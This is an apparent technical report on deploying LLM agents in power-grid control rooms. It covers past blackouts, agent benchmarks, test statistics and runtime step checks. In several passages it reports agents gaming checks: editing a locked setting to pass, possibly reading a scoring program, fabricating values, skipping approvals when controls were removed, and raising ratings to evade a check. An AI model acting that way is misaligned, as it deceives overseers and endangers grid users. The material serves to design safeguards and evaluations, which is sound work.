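The effect of the forgotten estimator setting is hard to judge, because staff corrected it before the first of FirstEnergy's three lines failed. They then needed about 84 minutes to get the estimator working. If the automatic runs had been on, the estimator would probably have failed soon after 14:02, and an equally long repair would have ended at about 15:30, half an hour before the cascade. Someone would still have had to cut demand in that half hour. The omission therefore probably deprived operators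 of a chance to prevent the blackout, but it did not cause the blackout by itself.

A simple timer would have detected both computer failures by raising an alarm on a separate system whenever the estimator or the alarm program had produced no new output for ten minutes. An LLM agent that sorts alarms needs the same check on its alarm source, or it will report no problems when that source has stopped.

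### Correct steps with a side effect

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 is the hardest to trace to a wrong step. Between 12:03 and 12:22, power on the grid oscillated twice for several minutes. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) reports that Spanish and French operators followed a common protocol. They switched on extra lines, reduced the flow from Spain to France and set the direct-current link between the countries to carry a fixed amount of power. The oscillations died down, but the voltage rose.

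The rise follows from the way a high-voltage line both produces and absorbs reactive power. The net amount it produces is roughly

Q = BV² − 3XI²

where V is the voltage, I is the current in each phase, and B and X are properties of the line. Take a 400-kilovolt line about 200 kilometres long, with B at 0.72 millisiemens and X at 60 ohms. At 800 amperes, or about 554 MW, the two terms cancel. If exports fall and the current halves, the line produces a surplus of about 86 megavars, the unit of reactive power, and this raises the voltage. Switching on another line adds to the surplus, because the new line produces reactive power itself and also takes current off the others.

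Operators can absorb the surplus by connecting large coils, called shunt reactors, to the grid. They had disconnected some during the oscillations, when the voltage dipped. About 58 percent of reactor capacity was in use at 12:32, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing by the association of European transmission operators on the official investigation. Staff had to connect the rest by hand and ran out of time.

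At 12:32 the voltage was still below 420 kilovolts, but it then rose quickly. Some large solar and wind plants were reducing their output, and under Spanish rules the reactive power they absorbed fell in proportion. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada tripped on overvoltage and cut off 355 MW of generation, although the transmission side was at 417.9 kilovolts, within the normal range. Plants near Badajoz with 727 MW tripped at 12:33:16, and another 928 MW disconnected within the next two seconds. Each loss also removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage climbed further. By 12:33:24 the peninsula had separated from the rest of Europe. According to the trade site Digital Substation, Spain lost 25,638 MW of demand and Portugal lost 5,900 MW, which was all the demand in both countries.

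The Granada trip is the clearest trigger, though voltages were already rising. The weakness was a shortage of equipment that could absorb reactive power quickly enough. The operators' actions to damp the oscillations followed the protocol and worked as intended, so they were not errors in the usual sense, but they made the problem worse.

Responsibility for the shortage is disputed. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, argued that its reactors had worked correctly and that certain generators had failed to provide the dynamic voltage control that the rules required. The operator has an interest in blaming the generators, but the expert panel also found that some conventional generators fell short. The panel also named other causes, including the manual reactors and Spain's upper voltage limit of 435 kilovolts, which is close to the level at which generators disconnect. The panel's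 simulations, summarised in Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026), suggest that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, which supports its broader explanation.

A useful check after each action to damp the oscillations would have predicted the resulting voltage. It would also have compared the reactive power that equipment could still absorb with the amount the next generator trip would release. Such a check needs a full alternating-current power flow, not the DC approximation. It might still have missed the danger, because many plants had protection settings that differed from the requirements. The case for checking each step is therefore weaker here than in the other three blackouts.

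According to *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026), which reproduces part of the panel's report, the oscillations broke none of the official incident criteria, so a check against those criteria would have missed them. Even the extreme voltage during the collapse did not count as a voltage violation in Spain, because it lasted 16 seconds and the threshold is 30 seconds.

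### The time available for a check

| Blackout | Warning time before the cascade | Speed of the cascade |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 1 hour 52 minutes after the alarms failed | Grid broke up in about 6 minutes |
| 2006 | 31 minutes after the line was switched off | More lines tripped within seconds |
| 2011 | 44 minutes after IID's contingency result | Both transformers lost within 40 seconds |
| 2025 | About 10 minutes after the oscillations ended | Synchronism lost 22 seconds after the Granada trip |

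An LLM agent that takes a few minutes to run a study could have helped before each cascade, but hardly at all after it began. Conventional software could also have used the time before the cascades. IID's analysis had already found the danger, so a louder alarm would have been a simpler remedy than an agent.

The number of blackouts a year depends on both triggers and weaknesses, roughly as

N = λf

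where λ is the number of triggers a year and f is the share of the time the grid is too weak to withstand one. With 20 triggers a year and a weak grid 1 percent of the time, N is 0.2, or one blackout every five years. An agent that skips steps in switching orders raises λ. An agent that reaches false-safe conclusions raises f, and staff may not notice for years, because nothing happens until a trigger arrives. The formula assumes that triggers and weaknesses are independent. They were not in 2006, when the insecure grid led staff to attempt the switching that set off the cascade.

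### How far the comparison with agents goes

Investigators start from a blackout and look for wrong steps, so their reports cannot show how often a wrong step leads to a blackout. Probably only a tiny share do. E.ON Netz had switched off the same line several times in earlier years, and the line in Arizona had tripped repeatedly without a cascade. Some disturbances begin without a human error. A Czech incident in July 2025 started when a broken wire tripped a 400-kilovolt line, according to ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026). Generation then fell unexpectedly, and other lines became overloaded.

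The investigations are good evidence that a wrong or missing step can matter a great deal on a weak grid, but they don't show how often an LLM agent would make such an error. An agent would not lose its place because of a telephone call, but it can lose its place when the software shortens its record of the task. Ordinary software can keep a list of completed steps for an agent, but it could do the same for a technician, so this is a weak argument for using an LLM.

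People also tend to make different mistakes at different times, while copies of one agent can all make the same mistake at once. Suppose 100 control rooms on one connected grid each carry out a switching job on the same day. If each job is done by a person with an independent 1 percent chance of a serious error, the expected number of errors is one, and the chance of ten or more is about 1 in 13 million. Now suppose all 100 use the same agent, which makes no errors unless a fault affects every copy, and the chance of that fault is 0.1 percent. The expected number of errors falls to 0.1, but the chance of 100 errors on the same day is 1 in 1,000.

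Real agents would fall between these extremes, since their tasks and data differ across control rooms. But an N-1 secure grid is operated to withstand the loss of only one element at a time, so an agent that errs less often than people could still cause more large blackouts.

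## Testing the agent before it is used

Staff cannot learn from blackout reports how often their utility's own agent would take a wrong step, so they have to measure it. In the simplest test, they give the agent problems with known answers and count how many it gets right. But if 95 of 100 test cases are secure, an agent that reports "secure" every time scores 95 percent and misses all five insecure cases. An agent that reaches the right answer from an outdated load reading also gets full marks. Rojas and colleagues warn that a success rate alone hides violated operating limits and figures the agent made up for its report.

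A better test also scores the steps the agent took to reach its answer. Ordinary software can read the evidence log, which records the agent's inputs, tool calls, results and approvals, and check whether each required step ran on the right case with fresh data. It can also compare every claim in the final report with a tool result.

### What the agent found, proved and reported

*PowerAgentBench-SS* turns this idea into four numbers for contingency studies. Before the test, the evaluator calculates every contingency and keeps the results hidden. Let O be the set of worst cases, V the cases the agent tested with a valid calculation, and D̂ the cases in its final report. Then

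submitted recall = |D̂ ∩ O| / |O|

evidence-backed recall = |D̂ ∩ V ∩ O| / |O|

found recall = |V ∩ O| / |O|

Suppose the five worst outages are A, B, C, D and E. The agent tests A, B, C and D, but its report lists A, B, C and E. Submitted recall is 4/5, because the report lists four of the five. Evidence-backed recall is 3/5, because the agent never tested E. Found recall is 4/5, because the agent tested four of the five, including D, which it left out of the report. A final-answer test would measure only submitted recall, and would count the guess about E the same as the calculation for A.

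The fourth number is the false-safe rate. If D is the set of all dangerous cases,

false-safe rate = |D \ (D̂ ∩ V)| / |D|

This measure is the share of dangerous cases missing from the tested part of the report. It counts an omission even if the agent never called the case safe, so it is broader than the usual meaning of a false-safe conclusion. That is reasonable for a contingency report, since an operator will probably assume that any outage missing from the list is harmless. A companion measure weights each missed case by severity, so missing a slight overload counts less than missing a collapse.

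The pilot used a 39-bus network with 46 lines and transformers, which gives 1,035 possible double outages. Agents could test only 80 of them and had to report the worst 20. Each agent did this on eight variants of the network with different loads and generation.

| Method | Cases tested | Found recall | Evidence-backed recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank by loading, then test the top 80 | 80 | 0.519 | 0.519 |
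| GPT-5.5 | 80 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Qwen3.5 | 80 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Random choice | 80 | 0.079 | 0.079 |
| Command-R | 19 | 0.131 | 0.019 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 28 | 0.013 | 0.013 |

The first row is a short script that ranks pairs of line outages on the assumption that losing two heavily loaded lines is worse than losing two lightly loaded ones. It found about ten of the 20 worst outages, while GPT-5.5 found six. Every agent had a tool that produced the same ranking, so GPT-5.5 could have matched the script by testing the top of that list. It could not have known in advance which of its ranking tools would work best, but an engineer would probably have tried more than one. Qwen3.5 used its whole budget on the list from a different ranking tool and did no better than chance.

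Command-R found some severe outages, including cases nearly as bad as the worst, but submitted a report in only one of the eight variants. A utility could probably fix this with a few lines of code that submit the results automatically, whereas GPT-5.5's weaker search would need a better method. Agents could also propose changes to generator output that would make the worst outages less severe. None of the language models tried this, but a script did and reduced the severity by 7.7 percent.

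The pilot used the DC approximation, so its results don't cover voltage. An ordinary computer can also solve all 1,035 cases in seconds, so the limit of 80 is useful only for imitating networks too large to search completely. The false-safe rate is flawed here too, because the evaluator counted 52 outages as dangerous but a report could list only 20. Even a perfect agent would have a false-safe rate of 32/52, or 62 percent. A utility that adopts the measure should let the agent report every dangerous case it finds.

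### Near-perfect scores on small problems

Agents look much better in Trashchenkov's *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026). It covers 41 kinds of task, from fault currents to battery schedules, each small enough to fit in one file. The agent writes its answer in a fixed format, and a program recalculates the physics. An answer that breaks a hard limit scores zero, however well the agent explains it. Codex with GPT-5.5 and Cursor's own agent each gave acceptable answers on 40 of the 41 published cases and on all 41 new cases generated from a private seed.

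These tasks differ from the contingency pilot mostly in the work they require. Here the agent receives all the data at once and has to apply a known method, whereas in the pilot it had to decide which of 1,035 cases to calculate. A high score on compact tasks is therefore a reasonable entry requirement for an agent, but weak evidence that it can run a study.

Smaller and cheaper models did worse, and some of their errors were serious. One reported a fault current a thousand times too small, which could lead an engineer to choose a breaker that cannot interrupt the real current. Others violated a battery's charge limits or gave the wrong answer on whether a plant could ride through a fault. A utility that must keep its data on its own computers may have no stronger model available.

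The software around the model affected the score as much as the choice of model. GLM-4.6 averaged 0.78 when it ran in OpenCode, a general agent program, and 0.44 in Aider, which is built for editing code. A utility should therefore test the complete agent it intends to use, with its own instructions and tools, because a published score for the model may not apply to that agent.

The agents also exposed a mistake in the benchmark. One task was to locate a damaged section of a feeder from fault indicators and customer complaints. Three different agents named the same, correct section, but the evaluator marked all three wrong because its model had placed one indicator on the wrong side of the fault. Trashchenkov had checked the evaluator against a reference solver, but both used the same faulty function, so their results matched. When every agent fails a test in the same way, someone should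 check the test first, ideally against a case worked out by hand.

### Failures after the data arrived

Many grid tasks depend on finding the right records, but an agent that has them may still reach the wrong answer. *PowerBench* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with 300 questions about 761 fictional devices, which came with two years of hourly readings and almost 25,000 documents. An agent had to search these itself, within 50 tool calls and 300 seconds. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, answered 74.2 percent of questions completely correctly, averaged over three kinds of task, but only 48.7 percent of those that compared several devices.

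The logs show that agents could retrieve much of the required evidence and still answer incorrectly. On the comparison questions, Kimi K3 retrieved about 68 percent of the evidence, more than most models, and 97 percent of its tool calls worked, but it answered only 2.7 percent of the questions correctly. On questions about how one device's readings changed after an inspection, DeepSeek V4 Pro retrieved almost 96 percent of the evidence but got only half of the answers right. Most of its remaining errors came from calculations over the readings, such as finding when a value first crossed a threshold, and from assembling the answer, so better search would not fix them. An outage reviewer also has to make comparisons when several outages overlap, so a utility should score search and comparison separately.

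### Dynamic studies and failed power flows

*PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on what happens in the seconds after a disturbance. In the first task, a solar plant's computer model failed all eight quality tests because its voltage controls reacted too strongly. The agent could change only four control settings and had at most five attempts. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 each repaired the plant model in all ten runs, usually by cutting all four settings to about a tenth of their original values. Haiku 4.5 succeeded in nine.

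In the second task, agents estimated which three of ten short circuits were the most dangerous, simulated those three and tested remedies. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in all ten runs, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 in nine, and Haiku 4.5 in seven. A small Qwen model failed every time, mainly because it could not operate the simulator. In the first task, the benchmark also scores whether agents follow instructions, separately from whether they succeed. An agent that passes every test by editing a locked setting rightly gets no credit, because no grid operator would accept a grid model repaired that way.

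The newest of these grid benchmarks is *RestoreBench* by Mansutti, Pomarico and colleagues (2026). Agents receive a network whose power flow does not converge for lack of reactive power, and must restore a solution by adjusting generator voltages, transformers and switchable reactive equipment. To count as a success, the power flow must converge, respect generator limits and keep every customer connected. Voltages can still be outside the normal range, which the benchmark reports separately, so a utility would have to add voltage limits before using it as an acceptance test.

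Agents that could test each change in a simulator generally did better than a chatbot that had to name all its changes in advance. Dividing the work among three agents raised the cost without consistently improving the results. Mansutti and colleagues first solved each of the 46 cases per network with an automated search that used the same controls as the agents, to make sure a solution existed. Because that search can already do the job, a utility should compare it with the agents on time and quality before choosing an LLM.

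| Benchmark | What the agent does | Most recent models tested |
|---|---|---|
| *PowerAgentBench-SS* | Finds the worst double outages | GPT-5.5 |
| Trashchenkov | Solves 41 kinds of compact task | GPT-5.5, Composer 2.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Repairs a plant model, ranks short circuits | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Wang and colleagues | Searches records and compares devices | GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 |
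| Mansutti and colleagues | Restores a failed power flow | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 |

OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.6 Sol and then GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic has moved on to Claude Opus 5.5. None of the five benchmarks has tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. The 0.300 figure for GPT-5.5 is probably the most likely to be out of date, because a stronger model might compare the ranking tools before using up its budget. The weaknesses of small local models are likely to last longer in practice, since utilities replace such models less often.

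### An agent study on a 2,000-bus grid

Benchmarks use short tasks with known answers. In *AI Agents Executing an RMS and EMT Ride-Through Workflow*, Kemabonta, Ombuki and Abdelnour (2026) instead gave agents a job that takes engineers many steps, and recorded the errors they found. The agents had to assess whether a 133-megawatt battery and a 130-megawatt data centre at the same site would behave acceptably during faults, using a public, synthetic model of the Texas grid with 2,000 buses.

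Two agents, both running Grok 4.7, carried out the simulations. One simulated the whole grid using averaged voltages and currents, which is fast enough for a large network. The other simulated the waveforms in steps of 10 to 50 microseconds, on a reduced network around the site. The authors fixed 15 pass-or-fail criteria before the first simulated fault and stored a digital fingerprint of the file containing them, so that any later edit would show. They also told the agents never to loosen a criterion, to log every attempt, and to stop and report when blocked.

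The published list contains ten errors.

| Error | Who caught it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Results changed too much with the simulation's time step, twice | The agent's own check | The agent corrected when a control switches |
| Exported network data had two electrical properties swapped | A cross-check between the agents | Corrected export |
| Runs with six voltage dips stopped at 77.3 seconds | Authors | Retries with half the time step |
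| The simulation was far too slow because it kept rebuilding its equations | Authors | Reuse of the equations and a longer time step |
| That reuse produced a false voltage collapse at light load | Authors | Retry with fresh equations |
| The agent treated a real runaway as a numerical fault | Authors | Reclassified as loss of synchronism |
| A stopping rule ended runs too early | Authors | New rule |
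| One program's light-load model was invalid after three tries | The agent reported it | Results from another program used |
| Voltage reached 2.39 times normal after a fault cleared | Review of the report | New breaker model |
| The first waveform report left out a set of 220 test rows | Authors | The agent added the tests |

The authors caught six of the ten errors while overseeing the agents. The agents' own checks caught two, an agent reported one itself, and a review of a report caught the last. The sixth error is the most worrying for grid security, because the agent had evidence that the grid was unstable and wrongly attributed it to a software problem. The fourth and fifth show that a repair can introduce a new error. An author realized that something must be wrong with a simulation that was taking days, and the agent made it faster, but the faster version showed a collapse that had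 not happened.

The count of ten is probably too low. Kemabonta and colleagues also mention two problems that are not on the list. Two supposedly different cases had identical result files, and some waveform runs had the plant producing 130 megawatts when the plan called for charging at 133. They wrote the criteria and reviewed the results themselves, so an independent reviewer might find more.

The study's results also need checking, because generators somewhere in the grid lost synchronism in all 44 whole-grid simulations. The authors repeated 15 of these without the battery and data centre, and in 13 the same generators still lost synchronism. A real grid that lost synchronism after every disturbance on the list would not be fit to run, so the cause may lie in the network model or its settings. The agents finished the assigned procedure, but someone still has to check whether its results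 make sense.

The work took 3.8 days from the first message to the final report, and the authors sent at least 63 messages. Of these, 38 were check-ins sent partly to keep a cloud computer running, so 63 overstates the number of corrections. No engineer did the same study by hand for comparison, so the time saved is unknown. The errors in the table are more useful to a utility, which can plant similar ones in its own tests to see whether its agent notices them.

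### Replaying old cases and planting faults

A good test plan starts with past outage requests, overloads and switching jobs. Staff collect these cases and save the data as it stood at the time, including the network model and the age of each reading. The agent works through each case without access to what happened next. The set should include both dangerous cases and similar-looking safe ones, such as the same line outage on a day with less demand. Otherwise, an agent can score well by always raising the alarm.

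Engineers should disguise well-known cases before using them as tests. Reports on the 2003 and 2006 blackouts, for example, are public, and an LLM may have learned their conclusions during training. Engineers can change the names, loads and layout and then recalculate the answer, much as Trashchenkov generates fresh cases from a private seed. They should also keep the answers where the agent's tools cannot reach them, because an agent that can read files may find the scoring program.

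Tests should also vary the wording of the request. In *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning*, agents put cost ahead of feasibility because cost came first in the prompt. They also struggled with the phrase "most critical lines" and missed an outage for which no feasible dispatch existed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 needed the fewest rounds of work but missed a critical outage, so a test plan that scores agents on speed could select the wrong one.

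The next step is to break things on purpose.

| Planted fault | What a sound agent does |
|---|---|
| The state estimate is 20 minutes old and has the correct timestamp | Fetches a new one or stops |
| The same old estimate has a current timestamp | Compares it with separate meter readings and reports the mismatch |
| The solver fails to converge but still returns numbers | Reports no result for that case |
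| The outage list omits a neighbouring operator | States that the study is incomplete |
| A load is a thousand times too small | Rejects the input |
| The results stop after the first page | Fetches the other pages |
| A command succeeds, but the confirmation never arrives | Reads the equipment's state before trying again |

The last row matters for any agent that issues commands, because repeating a command that has already worked can change a plant's output twice.

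Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, used such faults to test a control-room assistant on a model of the Greek grid. Their 118 tasks, each run five times, included ten with missing data and eight in which a program behind the assistant failed. The assistant correctly handled all 40 runs with program failures and 47 of the 50 with missing data. In the other three, it correctly replied that the data was unavailable but had not checked, so a test of the final answer alone would have passed them.

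Each run was scored from stored records of what the tools did rather than from the assistant's own account. A run did not count as a pass if the planted fault never reached the assistant. Utilities should copy this rule, because otherwise an agent that skips the step with the bad data will seem to have handled it.

### Running the same case again

Because an LLM agent's steps vary from run to run, a single run is weak evidence. In a fault-diagnosis test outside the grid, reported in *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), one agent using the smaller model GPT-5.6 Luna solved 62 percent of the cases in one pass, 69 percent in another and 76 percent in a third. A utility that compared two vendors on a single pass could easily choose the worse one. Four of the five benchmarks above report no repeated runs of the same case by their LLM agents.

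The usual measure of consistency is pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k runs of a task. It is easy to confuse with pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k runs. Pass@k is the wrong measure for a control room because nobody there knows which of the k answers is right. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), for example, GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded at least once in three attempts on 54 percent of one group of 48 analysis tasks, but succeeded in all three on only 31 percent.

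If runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k runs succeed is pass^k = pᵏ. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) cautions that real runs often depart from this formula, and the departure helps show how an agent fails. For example, two agents can each be right 90 percent of the time but make different kinds of errors. The first has an independent 10 percent chance of error on every run, so it gets a task right eight times in a row only 43 percent of the time. The second always fails the same one task in ten and always gets the rest right, so its score for eight runs stays at 90 percent. Running each agent three times and comparing the answers would expose many of the first agent's errors but none of the second's, because the second would give the same wrong answer each time. Staff would have to find the kind of task the second agent cannot do and stop assigning it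 to that agent.

It is unclear whether newer models solve this problem. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, moving from Luna to the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol cut the share of cases with mixed results from about a third to 7 or 8 percent. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) cites earlier work in which reliability did not improve as much as capability. In *ChiProgramBench* (2026), where agents reconstruct electronic circuits from experiments, two runs of the same task still differed by about 15 points out of 100 for GPT-6 Astra and 16 for Claude Opus 5.5. Although this task is far from grid work, the variation is enough reason to keep repeating runs with the latest models.

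### How many runs are enough

Suppose an agent completes n independent test runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that the record leaves plausible at 95 percent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Clean runs | Failure rate could still be | Failures in 500 requests |
|---|---|---|
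| 10 | 26% | 130 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 5 |
| 1,416 | 0.21% | 1 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 1 every two nights, at 500 a night |

Opus 4.8 succeeded in all ten runs on the solar plant model, but that result is therefore still compatible with failure in a quarter of runs. The third row gives the number of runs, across four models, in which Mylonas and colleagues found no breach of their four safety rules.

If the agent fails once during testing, a utility needs 473 runs instead of about 300 to show a failure rate below 1 percent. If engineers then change the agent to fix the failure, they have a new agent and must restart the count, preferably on cases they did not use to design the fix. The same applies when a vendor updates the underlying model, so a purchase contract should lock the model version or require notice of changes.

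The formula assumes independent runs, but repeats of the same case are usually not independent. In the Greek tests, the 118 requests had only 87 different wordings, and all twelve multi-step tasks used the same two tools in the same order. Mylonas and colleagues warn that their bound applies only to the benchmark, because repeated runs of related tasks are not independent samples of live operation.

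A rough correction comes from survey statistics. If staff run each case m times, and ρ measures how strongly failures on the same case go together (0 for not at all, 1 for completely), then n runs are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Take 300 clean runs made up of 30 cases with ten runs each. If ρ is 0, the bound is 1 percent. If ρ is 0.5, the runs are worth about 55 and the bound is 5.3 percent. If ρ is 1, they are worth only 30, and the bound is 9.5 percent. A utility with a fixed budget should therefore spend most of it on different cases. Three to five repeats on some of them are enough to see whether the agent is erratic.

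Testers need to count dangerous cases separately. If 2 percent of outage requests contain a serious hidden conflict, a random sample of 300 will include about six. An agent that catches all six could still miss 39 percent of such conflicts. To bound the miss rate near 1 percent, testers need about 300 dangerous cases, which few utilities will find in their archives. Engineers can create more by raising demand or adding outages in a simulator until the grid is insecure. These cases will be less varied than real ones, so the bound will be somewhat optimistic.

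The cost of running the LLM seldom limits testing. The RestoreBench tests cost about $978 for seven models, each tested in three designs on 92 cases, or roughly 50 cents a run. At that price, 3,000 runs would cost about $1,500. Preparing 3,000 different cases with trustworthy answers takes far more work than running them.

Testing alone also cannot prove the very low error rates that some jobs require. To show that an agent makes a fatal error in fewer than one switching order in a million, a utility would need about three million test runs without a fatal error. For such work, separate checks and people have to provide the protection, and the tests should show that these safeguards still work when the agent is wrong.

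### Shadow operation

Replayed cases test the agent only on problems that someone chose to save. In shadow operation, the agent works on live data without affecting the grid, so it also encounters late readings, renamed equipment and overloaded databases, which the saved cases may not include.

Staff should make their own decisions before seeing the agent's answer. Otherwise they may adopt it, and their agreement will be weak evidence that it is right. When they disagree, another engineer should judge both answers without knowing which is the agent's. The reviewer should also check a random sample of agreements, because the agent and the staff may have used the same stale reading. For contingency studies, a conventional program can later recalculate every outage with corrected data, since the absence of a blackout does not show that the agent was right.

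A utility should continue the shadow period until the agent has been tested in the conditions that make its job hard, such as a summer peak, the busiest maintenance season and at least one storm. The number of cases is a poor guide to how long this should take. An agent that reviews 500 requests a night reaches 3,000 in six nights, but all of them come from one week of one season. An agent that studies contingencies every 15 minutes reaches 3,000 in about a month, but each study is nearly the same as the one before. If a condition does not occur, staff can replay a past example and record that the agent has never been tested on it live.

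Agents that take several actions in a row are also harder to test in shadow mode. In the two-line example, the agent closes line C and then opens B. In shadow mode the first command is not carried out, so the next reading still shows C open. A sound agent stops there, and the test never reaches the second command. Engineers can instead copy the live state into a simulator at the start of each job and let the agent finish the sequence there. The simulator will not reproduce a stuck breaker or a crew that is late to leave the line unless someone adds them, so the planted faults should include both.

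## Checking and limiting each action while the agent works

Testing cannot rule out a rare fatal error, so a utility also needs software that checks each action before it reaches the grid and blocks any that fail. This check must be ordinary code that the LLM cannot skip or edit, not an instruction in its prompt.

Mylonas and colleagues measured the effect of such code on their model of the Greek grid. Their control-room assistant could use only nine listed tools, had a limit of five steps per request, and needed an operator's approval for any tool with side effects. Software copied every figure in the results from a tool's output. When they removed these controls but kept the same LLM and tools, all 45 runs that needed approval went ahead without it. Only 39 percent of the answers had a tool result supporting every figure, and the assistant made up values in all 30 runs with missing data.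 The tools that needed approval only started simulations and forecasts, but an agent with access to a breaker would need the same controls even more.

### The checks in order

The step check begins with the data. Software checks that each reading is within an age limit, looks for gaps and compares important readings with a second meter. The Greek assistant's software never turns a missing measurement into a zero, and it replaces the answer with a warning if fewer than half of the expected readings are present. That threshold is too lenient for switching, where the safety of an action can depend on a single missing flow reading. Engineers should list the readings each action depends on and require all of them.

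The next check is that the command names equipment in the current network model, that the operation suits that equipment, and that the value lies between its lower and upper limits in the stated unit. When Mylonas and colleagues turned off only their check of tool inputs, 18 of 36 malformed requests went through. The agent that Yang and colleagues built for distribution networks treats output in the wrong format as a possible hallucination and sends it back for correction. Corrections need a limit, or the agent can keep trying until something passes. In the Greek tests, one run without the step limit made 14 tool calls.

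A well-formed command can still be dangerous. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) simulated 500 attacks on an agent that controls a 14-bus network, using a random generator in place of the LLM. The generator proposed 421 unsafe actions, and a check of format and range let all of them through. Rafy set the share of unsafe proposals in advance, so it doesn't estimate how often a real LLM would make them.

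The software then tests the preconditions, such as whether a bypass switch is closed. On the live grid, it should read the switch's position instead of relying on the agent's record, which shows only that the agent sent a command. Similarly, the technician in Arizona had written a time beside a step he had skipped. Badmus and Pandey point out that if the software blocks a call before the action, nothing changes and there is nothing to undo.

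Before the first command, software should simulate the whole sequence and run power flow and contingency analysis on every intermediate state as well as the last. Otherwise, the agent could complete three steps, find the fourth impossible, and leave the grid in a bad position. Before each command, the software should check the next state again with fresh data.

A check that blocks every action that leaves a violation is too strict when the grid is already insecure, because it rules out actions that would solve only part of the problem. Engineers need a second rule for such cases, for example that an action must reduce the worst overload without creating a new violation. They should write this rule in advance so that nobody has to switch off the check in an emergency.

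Interlocks and protection relays are the next barrier. An interlock is a mechanical or electrical device, or fixed logic, that blocks a dangerous operation such as closing an earthing switch onto a live line. This barrier must keep working when every earlier check has failed, so the agent must not be able to bypass interlocks or change relay settings. The agent also must not be able to edit the ratings, network model or tolerances that the step check uses, because an agent that can raise a line's rating can get any overload on that line past the check.

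The software pauses before a step that is hard to undo and waits for a person to approve it. In the Greek design, each approval works once, expires after five minutes by default, and covers only one user, session, tool and set of inputs. The approval is not tied to a particular state of the grid, so the software should repeat the checks afterward. The pause also cannot correct a wrong approval request. In three runs, the assistant asked for approval to study the loss of one line when the original request was for two.

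After the command, the software waits for the grid to settle and compares each measurement mᵢ with the predicted value pᵢ. The agent may continue only if

|mᵢ − pᵢ| ≤ tᵢ

for every measurement, where the tolerance tᵢ allows for meter error and ordinary changes in demand. This can catch an error that the agent and the earlier checks share. In the three-line example, the stale reading predicts 60 MW on each line after C closes, but the meters show about 77, so the agent stops before it opens B. However, the comparison comes too late if the action does its damage at once. In 2006, E.ON Netz's line tripped within seconds of the wrong step.

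If the values differ too much, the agent needs a safe stop. The software cancels the remaining commands, blocks new ones and shows the operator which steps have taken effect. Doing nothing further is not always safe. If a battery is relieving an overload when the agent stops, for example, someone has to take over before the battery runs empty. Engineers should therefore define a safe stop for each step. Conventional automation or manual control is the fallback in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from US cybersecurity and law-enforcement agencies and partner agencies in six other countries.

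### A step check in pseudocode

```
check_and_run(action):
    state = read_grid()
    if state is old, incomplete or contradicted by other meters: safe_stop()
    if action is not on the allowed list: reject()
    if equipment name, unit or value is invalid: reject()
    if any precondition is false in state: reject()

    predicted = power_flow(state with action applied)
    if predicted fails: reject()
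    for each contingency c:
        result = power_flow(predicted with c out of service)
        if result fails: reject()

    if action is hard to undo and has no approval:
        wait for approval, then start again from the top

    send(action)
    wait until the grid settles
    measured = read_grid()
    if measured differs too much from predicted: safe_stop()
```

Both reject() and safe_stop() end the procedure. A calculation "fails" if it does not converge, or if its result shows a broken operating limit or more lost supply than the rules allow. The test for lost supply needs its own code, because some solvers leave disconnected buses out of the calculation and still converge.

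In the three-line example, the contingency loop stops the wrong order because once B is open, losing A would cut off the town.

### Grid-Agent's validation and rollback

Grid-Agent, the prototype by Zhang and colleagues, tries each plan on a simulated copy of the network and rolls the copy back if the plan does not improve it. Before each action, the executor checks that the command is well formed and will not make the power flow fail. After the plan runs, the validator checks for new violations as well as the original ones.

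These are useful checks on a plan, but they ignore contingencies, so they would accept the wrong order in the three-line example. The published algorithm also recalculates the violations after each action, but uses the result only to stop early once none remain, so a plan that overloads a line at step two and relieves it at step three passes. This is harmless in a simulation, but on a live grid the line could trip before step three.

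The rollback appears in the paper's text but not in its algorithm, so an engineer who copied the algorithm would leave it out. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the safeguards make Grid-Agent suitable for critical infrastructure. Tests on small simulated networks are not enough to support this conclusion, which also conflicts with their description of Grid-Agent as an exploration rather than a finished product.

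A simulation is easy to restore because reloading a file returns every load, breaker position and battery charge to its old value. On a live grid, demand has changed in the meantime, generators need minutes to move back, relays may have tripped other equipment, and customers may have lost supply. Returning to the earlier state means carrying out a new action sequence from the present one, with the same checks on each step.

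The old layout may no longer be safe. Suppose the agent carries out the three-line job correctly at 180 MW, and demand then rises to 230 MW. If the agent used its saved file as a recovery plan, it would restore the original layout, with A and B in service and C open, and leave the town's supply insecure. The secure choice is to put B back in service and keep C closed, provided no crew has started work on B.

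### What the checks miss

| Check | What can still get through |
|---|---|
| Data quality | A plausible wrong value with a current timestamp |
| Names, units and ranges | A valid command for the wrong line |
| Preconditions | A condition that nobody wrote down |
| Power flow and contingencies | Errors in the network model, and oscillations |
| Interlocks and protection | A harmful operation that their fixed logic allows |
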